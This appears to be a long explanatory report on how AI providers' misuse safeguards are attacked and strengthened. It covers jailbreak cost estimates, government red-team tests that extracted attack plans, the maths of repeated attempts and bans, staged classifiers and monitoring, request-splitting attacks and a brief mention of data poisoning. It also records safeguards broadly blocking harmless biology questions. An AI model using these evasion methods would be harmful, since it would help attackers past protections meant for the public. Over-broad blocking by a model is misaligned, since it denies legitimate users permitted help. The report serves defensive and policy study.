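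Biology is the only risk area where the cost estimates include no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert found ten in biology for Grok 4.3, the previous version, but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A company can evidently strengthen its safeguards in one area without strengthening them in others.

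AISI saw a similar pattern in its own tests. AISI's Davies reported in 2025 that its experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes to find one for other harmful content.

However, FAR.AI may have undercounted the successful jailbreaks in biology. When its staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated graders had wrongly reported a success in only 2.3% of the cases where the attack had failed, but had missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If those misses fell evenly across attacks, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% of them, below the 75% bar. The bar was still reachable, since ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 met it.

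FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped anyone cause harm. It only tested conversations, so the hacking results do not show how easily someone could misuse a model that carries out a long attack by itself.

### The minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of the attacks it covers should reliably produce usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

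The argument for the standard is that developers can meet it with existing defences. Several already use these defences and have described them publicly, so FAR.AI treats failure to meet the standard as a matter of engineering and investment. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

Meeting the standard is only weak evidence that a model is secure. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. These cost more to run but can be especially effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

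A model could also meet the standard by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second figure, a drop in successful attacks might only mean the provider is turning away more legitimate users.

Some models are much easier to break than any of the four on the leaderboard. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous version worked without changes. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of the same model to draft the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

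### What a tester can do in a day

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four ordinary consumer services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the services to a bombing and two to an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that all four produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours.

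Safeguards responded in every test, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them each time with common methods. Its staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, so the services mainly saved time, assembling in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's test, but a few months later the latest Claude and GPT models withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Both results can be right because GAO tested earlier versions and needed only one usable plan, while FAR.AI required a method that worked on three-quarters of the requests in a risk area. FAR.AI's attacks also could not adapt to each refusal, as a person in a conversation can.

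GAO's results cannot establish a success rate or a ranking of the services. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each service once and did not disclose which service produced which plan. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

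### Why a low success rate may not be enough

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026 tests, the chance for attempts to get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

A 1.4% chance sounds small, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

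1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1.4%, each attempt fails 98.6% of the time. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.986^50, or 49%, so the attacker succeeds at least once 51% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to Gray Swan's other results.

| Model and risk area | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 50 | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 51% | 50 |
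| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 77% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 69% | 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 81% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 95% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 96% | 11 |

Halving the success rate only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. At a success rate of 0.7%, the attacker would need 99 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, which is little obstacle to someone who can automate them.

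One success may not help an attacker much, though. Suppose a project requires 20 separate answers and the attacker has to get past the safeguards separately for each one. At a 1.4% success rate per attempt, that would take about 1,400 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work, which is why FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on many requests. Gray Swan's figures are higher for biology than for chemistry, while FAR.AI found the reverse for Grok and Gemini, but the two organisations tested different models and counted different things.

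### Why attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. In practice, an attacker who fails once is more likely than average to fail again, because they have the same skills and often try the same idea.

Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 14% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The average success rate is 1.4%. After 50 attempts each, nearly all the skilled attackers have succeeded at least once, so about 10% of all attackers have broken through. If every attacker had a 1.4% success rate, about 51% would have.

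A contest that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 suggests that skill differs widely. The 4,508 participants sent the models 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which resulted in a break. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. If everyone had sent the average of nearly 1,300 messages with a 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Some of those who failed may have given up early, since a person who sends ten messages at those odds has a 75% chance of achieving no breaks.

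Requests also differ in difficulty. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which success followed a power law as attempts increased, so the remaining failures disappeared more slowly than the simple formula predicts. This can happen even if attempts on any one request are independent, because the model soon answers the easy requests and further attempts go into the hard ones.

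Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who works out why an attempt failed is more likely to succeed on the next one. The true chance of success over 50 attempts could therefore be higher than 51%. FAR.AI's expert shows how much knowledge can matter against a weak model. A published average such as 1.4% thus tends to overstate what a novice could achieve by persistence alone and understate the danger from someone skilled.

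### How bans change the sum

Repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a probability r that the provider closes the account. The chance of breaking through before that happens is

q ÷ (q + r × (1 − q))

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding (q) and a hypothetical 5% chance of losing the attacker the account (r), the attacker succeeds on 22% of accounts and uses four or five accounts per success. If r rises to 20%, the attacker succeeds on only 7% of accounts and uses about 15 per success. The cost then depends mainly on the price of a new account, which FAR.AI's estimates leave out.

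Detection still matters after a jailbreak first works. Someone who needs 30 answers, each with a 5% chance of triggering a ban, has only a 21% chance of getting them all from one account. The provider may also fix the jailbreak, and opening a new account would not make it work again.

Bans do much less against people with a large supply of accounts, as Alibaba's copying of Claude showed. A ban also doesn't help when the attacker wants a single answer and the provider detects the misuse only after giving it.

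### Which way the balance is moving

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* reported some evidence that getting around safeguards was taking less effort relative to building and maintaining them. Its main example was data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a developer's training data. As few as 250 planted documents were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Data poisoning differs from jailbreaking a finished model, so this is weak evidence about the effort measured here.

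The same update found that models had become slightly better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to circumvent its safeguards. Developers' own figures, for models released up to July 2025, showed the success rate falling over time, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If those tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success.

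More direct evidence suggests that the best safeguards have become much harder to defeat. The time AISI's experts needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. FAR.AI says that the strongest safeguards it tested came from more than a year of work on layered defences and have proved much more robust than earlier versions. Gleave was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI has since reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that it significantly strengthened the model's protections against harmful hacking.

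More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In AISI's tests, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering investment, and the lack of progress outside biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 fits that view. Attackers can also use AI. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better at attacking other models and harder for weaker attackers to break. An unchanged model may therefore become easier to break as stronger open-weight models appear.

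No organisation has published consistent measurements over a long period, so the size of the trend is uncertain. The gap between providers is clearer. An attacker who can use any of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard can choose whichever one costs the least to get past the safeguards of and is good enough for the job. For chemical weapons, that costs about $100, however much the other companies have spent on safeguards.

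Attackers who need one of the best-defended models face a much higher price, but it may still be low for some of them. A minimum of $14,200 would deter most fraudsters, but a state agency could pay it many times over for a method that worked.

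## How do providers decide how strong their safeguards must be?

Providers start from what a model can do, using capability thresholds they set in advance. They start there because no single level of attack difficulty makes a model secure enough, since a level that deters a fraudster may not deter a state agency.

### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI works out how someone could use a model to cause such harm, then bases the thresholds on the abilities this would require. Abilities rated High make an existing danger significantly worse, while those rated Critical create a new kind of danger.

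| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of hacking, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Have safeguards against misuse before outside release, tighten its own security, and guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
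| Critical | Meet either of the two conditions below | Have safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release, and halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate |

A model meets the first Critical condition if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system is one that its owner has deliberately strengthened against attack. A model meets the second condition if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

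OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends what safeguards a model needs; a test score does not trigger these duties automatically. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Choosing the score that triggers a warning also takes judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which models predict how changes to a protein affect its function. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI provisionally set the warning line for Critical at 0.60 and acknowledged that the choice was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

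### The decision on Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had found to meet its Critical threshold for hacking. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result limited weight because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

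More relevant evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. When the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

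One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore seems to have read its own conditions cautiously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, similarly explains that the company has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. AISI's later Zero Energy test is closer to the second condition, since Astra took over a hardened network when given only a goal, although nobody was defending the network.

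OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Misuse was only part of the reason. After the Hugging Face incident, which involved no malicious user, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

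It is hard to tell whether OpenAI met its rule about halting development, which applies until the company has specified an adequate standard for Critical models. The announcement requires safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it sets no measurable level of protection against either.

### Which attackers the providers plan for

How strong a safeguard must be also depends on who will try to defeat it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes attackers in more detail than OpenAI's framework does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the relevant passages from the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

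| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Novices with basic training, then experts, for biology; professional hackers | People with an undergraduate science degree, then teams with support from recent PhDs | Not described |
| Money | Small operations and well-resourced groups | Small teams, then groups with millions of dollars | Low to medium for weapons; "well-resourced state actors" for hacking |
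| Persistence | Repeated attempts, reusable jailbreaks and work split across accounts | Attackers who keep adapting | Not described |
| Main exclusion | Misuse that falls short of severe harm | Hackers, because no threshold covers hacking | Theft of the model by most weapon-seekers |

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI and one for AI that automates research. The first weapons threshold is about novices making known weapons. The second is about a well-funded team that could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to help develop a new weapon. At the research threshold, the policy also considers teams backed by the most powerful states.

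However, Anthropic commits to less than it recommends. For the second weapons threshold, it recommends that all developers make a strong case that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak their models reliably. Anthropic itself commits to extending protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It says the standard behind those existing protections is aimed mainly at attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise. A state weapons programme could therefore face safeguards that satisfy the commitment but fall short of the recommendation.

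Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses its models against these thresholds, also omits hacking from its main threats. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd. He understands the argument that hacking may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice. Anthropic does restrict the use of its Fable model for hacking, but because the policy sets no threshold for hacking, no level of hacking ability obliges the company to strengthen those safeguards.

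The Risk Report also revealed that Anthropic had not fully kept one of its commitments. Its policy commits it to maintaining classifiers against novices seeking known weapons, but the gap that The Next Web reported left some contractors' conversations without them for 11 months. Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons as a result, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

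OpenAI, like Anthropic, assumes that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make the whole project difficult. For hacking, it considers entire campaigns, including ones that use a trusted customer's hijacked account. Its scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

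Google DeepMind's exclusion concerns theft. Zhang quotes its assumption that the people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing the model, compared with attackers in the tier that the research organisation RAND uses for cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The assumption may be reasonable for a lone novice, but it would be less safe if someone more skilled stole the model and passed it on.

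Zhang examined the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that many describe attackers too loosely to guide a test. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe none. Magic, a small company, gives an unusually specific description of a malicious computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies often leave terms such as "expert" and "well-resourced" undefined.

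Those gaps affect the results. Zhang asks, for instance, whether a test should allow a model five attempts at a task or 100. The number of attempts also matters for jailbreaks. At the 1.4% success rate that Gray Swan measured for one model, an attacker has a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a 76% chance in 100. A company that doesn't specify how many attempts it assumes an attacker will make could use either figure.

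### Expecting better attackers, or better models

These descriptions cover who might misuse a model, but include no explicit forecast that attackers will become more skilled or more numerous. Anthropic comes closest, saying in its policy that it expects to keep meeting its standard for known weapons but cannot guarantee it because of "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Anthropic therefore expects attackers to respond to safeguards, but the statement includes no estimate of how quickly and no claim that a stronger model will attract more of them.

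OpenAI calls for "safeguards that keep pace with capability", which is a general aim that would make sense even if the attackers never changed.

The thresholds do reflect part of the argument that capability attracts skilled attackers. Anthropic recommends defences against novices first, then expert teams, then states, as models become able to help each group. This matches the decision rule, in which experts gain little from a model that can do only what they already can. But a company can prepare for expert attackers without predicting that they will come. To make a forecast that outsiders could test, it would need to state, for example, how much it expects attempts by expert teams to rise in the six months after a release.

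### How bad is a particular jailbreak?

Once a model is in use, its provider has to decide how urgently to respond to each jailbreak. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It developed the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for its restricted Mythos model. The scale rates each jailbreak on four factors.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
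- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the method. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores 0.

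The first two factors roughly correspond to the gain, G, in the decision rule, and the other two to b, the burden of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic adds the scores, so a fairly weak jailbreak that anyone can find and use may rank alongside a powerful one that few people could reproduce. Anthropic then converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

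If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already produced something dangerous, such as details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain and the severity level are both zero, because every scanner already detects it. SecurityBrief UK explains that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available, or materially reduces the expertise, time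 or resources an attack requires.

A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools catch up, even if no one fixes it. Open-weight models are about six to seven months behind in hacking, so this could happen quickly. A rival's weak safeguards can also make a jailbreak on Anthropic's model less severe, if the rival's model gives attackers the same help.

For capability thresholds, the companies sometimes use a fixed comparison instead. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If each of five successive models cuts the time an expert needs for an attack by 20% compared with the previous model, each gain is modest, but the fifth model cuts the time by 67% compared with the original tools.

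### Who decides what is enough

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that this phrase would fit any level of danger and so does little to define one. The framework doesn't specify a required level of confidence that the safeguards work. The threshold for biology is also unclear, since a model that helps 0.01% of novices make a weapon is far less dangerous than one that helps all of them.

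The Astra announcement has the same weakness because it doesn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's minimum standard shows that it is possible to set a pass mark for at least some attacks.

A second objection is that each company judges its own work. Ailabwatch expects OpenAI's leadership to prevail even if the safety group or the board disagrees. OpenAI gets outside review when it thinks a release warrants it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

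Companies can also change the rules. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after it had the required safeguards. The current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. Thezvi thinks the revised wording is reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help with such weapons. He expects companies to find a way around a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to act cautiously with a dangerous model even if it technically stays below one. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have recently made good decisions about what to release.

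Competition can also weaken the standard. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another company has already released a comparably dangerous system, provided that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than that company's and OpenAI shares evidence of this. Anthropic can also take competitors' models into account, but if they play a major part in a decision to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report.

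Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will reveal a danger or which safeguards will be enough, because the technology is changing too fast. It concedes that leaving this open lets companies reach different views of what good safety work is, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge whether each developer has made an adequate case. It also argues that if one careful company stopped development alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says its earlier rules led it to build better classifiers, which is some evidence that a self-imposed standard can change what a company does.

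OpenAI publishes a summary of its safeguards assessment and withholds details that could help attackers, although it has shown its biological scenarios to selected outside experts. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to hide how a classifier works, but a weaker reason to withhold the success rate or cost of attack at which a model would be unfit for release.

Anthropic has committed to outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report. A separate check, about once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its safeguards worked.

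State laws add some outside pressure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

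These laws can broaden the range of harms a company plans for. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law and European rules covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. But Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular technical measures.

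Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes its law as the first in any state to do so (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests and installed the safeguards it promised. The auditor would find it much harder to show that a company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, unless the company or the law had first stated how much risk was too much.

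## How are blocking and monitoring being changed?

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had strengthened its safeguards partly because it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to value the model's abilities and try to get around the safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Both companies now block more requests as they arrive and look for misuse over longer periods. They also search for jailbreaks themselves, hoping to fix them before attackers can use them.

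### What Fable 5 blocks

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Fable 5 adds classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flags a request, a weaker model answers instead and the user receives a notice. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because users still get an answer when a harmless request is flagged, Anthropic can accept more of these mistakes than if it refused flagged requests.

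For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | How the classifiers should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block for now |
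| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing updates, investigating an attack | Allow |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's ordinary work, and whether they are harmful depends on who is doing them and whether that person has permission. Anthropic often can't tell either from the request, so it blocks these uses until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

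If Fable 5 is the only model that can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block requests to find it. Once many models can find it, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. More of this work should become available as rival models improve.

The "safety margin" is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Only requests that look very clearly safe pass. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a minor jailbreak, which may unblock only these probably harmless requests.

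Within three days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It added that US government testers had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

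By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, which inconvenienced ordinary programmers even though the jailbreak, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

In biology, Anthropic started with an even broader block because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and about models' growing ability to do real scientific work. At launch, almost every biology question went to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

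Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later narrowed the block. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to flag, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then consulted experts, prepared new training examples based on the rules and retrained the classifier. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to a weaker model.

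Anthropic says that starting with a broad block, rather than refining the classifier first, let it release Fable 5 sooner by weeks or months. It also says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. Without a figure for how many it misses, outsiders cannot tell whether the 85% reduction weakened protection.

### How much better Astra is at refusing

For Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers that normally protect them, which an attacker using the public service would also face.

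The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had AI systems write the test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Such prompts make those models look worse than a fresh set of attacks would. Half of the prompts are a fairer test because they came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, but the published score combines both halves.

The measured improvement in biology refusals depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On OpenAI's high-risk biology jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% for Sol to 97.3% for Astra. In a separate test by the non-profit SecureBio, with safeguards in place, it rose from 66.2% to 82.9% on requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. The share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%, so some of the added protection also affected legitimate users.

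Stronger refusals also make the layers behind them more effective. If the classifiers missed 5% (an invented figure) of the attacks that get past the model, about 2% of all attacks would succeed against Sol and 0.4% against Astra. This assumes that attacks that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the classifiers. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the overlap between the attacks each one misses.

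### Checking requests in stages

An attacker can disguise the wording of a request, but the model still has to work out the harmful answer before it can give it. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity for signs of this while it is responding. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, OpenAI's system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it permanently. OpenAI applies these classifiers to higher-risk uses and has to train a new set for each model because the patterns differ.

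OpenAI checks all conversations in two stages. Fast classifiers first flag anything related to the biological, chemical or hacking risks that the check covers. A slower AI model trained to reason about safety rules then examines the flagged content and blocks high-risk answers.

The second stage is necessary because misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 of 100 million requests are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones still produces more than 100 false alarms for every true one. If a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, that falls to about 1.2 false alarms for every true one.

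| Stage | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the first filter alone creates about 16,800 hours of work. The second check cuts this to about 310 hours. It examines only 0.1% of the traffic, so even if it costs 100 times as much per request as the first filter, it adds only about a tenth to the total cost. However, it lets through 95 malicious requests in addition to the 50 that the first filter missed.

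In the same example, a wider safety margin blocks many more harmless requests. If the provider makes the first filter more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the system blocks 891 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones after the second check. That is 36 more malicious requests than before and about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 250 harmless requests for each extra malicious one. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if it would only improve a phishing email.

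### Catching people who need many answers

A system that misses 145 malicious requests may still catch everyone who sent them, if each person had to send many. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* made an early case for relying on this. The paper, from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, when the field had made slow progress against jailbreaks, argued that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse even if no single model resisted jailbreaks well.

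Its plan for biology starts with leaving biology data out of the main model's training. People who need help with biology would use a separate model trained on that data, after an identity check that makes it hard for a banned user to return. Several different AI monitors then score each request, human experts audit the most suspicious ones, and the provider bans anyone they catch and reports them to the authorities. Suppose the experts can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests and, as a result, have just a 5% chance of catching any particular malicious one. If a weapons project needs 100 requests, the chance of catching the person before they finish is

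1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

This calculation assumes that each request carries a separate 5% risk. Someone with a method that reliably fools every monitor could send 100 requests as safely as one. Redwood Research responds that such a method would be hard to develop, because the attacker would risk a ban with every failed test.

Having more would-be attackers also makes it more likely that at least one gets through. Even with a 99.4% chance of catching each person, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is about 70%. Redwood Research therefore suggests a rule that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with a provider's models, the provider must either close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

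For hacking, Redwood Research was willing to accept more missed misuse because it expected models to help hackers mainly by saving labour. It estimated that a provider might keep the damage below $100 million even if it let through as many as 100,000 malicious requests. That reasoning is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can take over a simulated company network for a median cost of $168. A single undetected session could do far more harm than when Redwood Research made its estimate.

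### Harmful work in harmless-looking pieces

Some attackers split a project into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers themselves. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. On models that refused less often, ordinary jailbreaks worked about as well as splitting, or better.

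Stronger refusals may therefore push attackers to split their projects into separate requests, which are harder to detect. Brown and colleagues scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard detector that looked at one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

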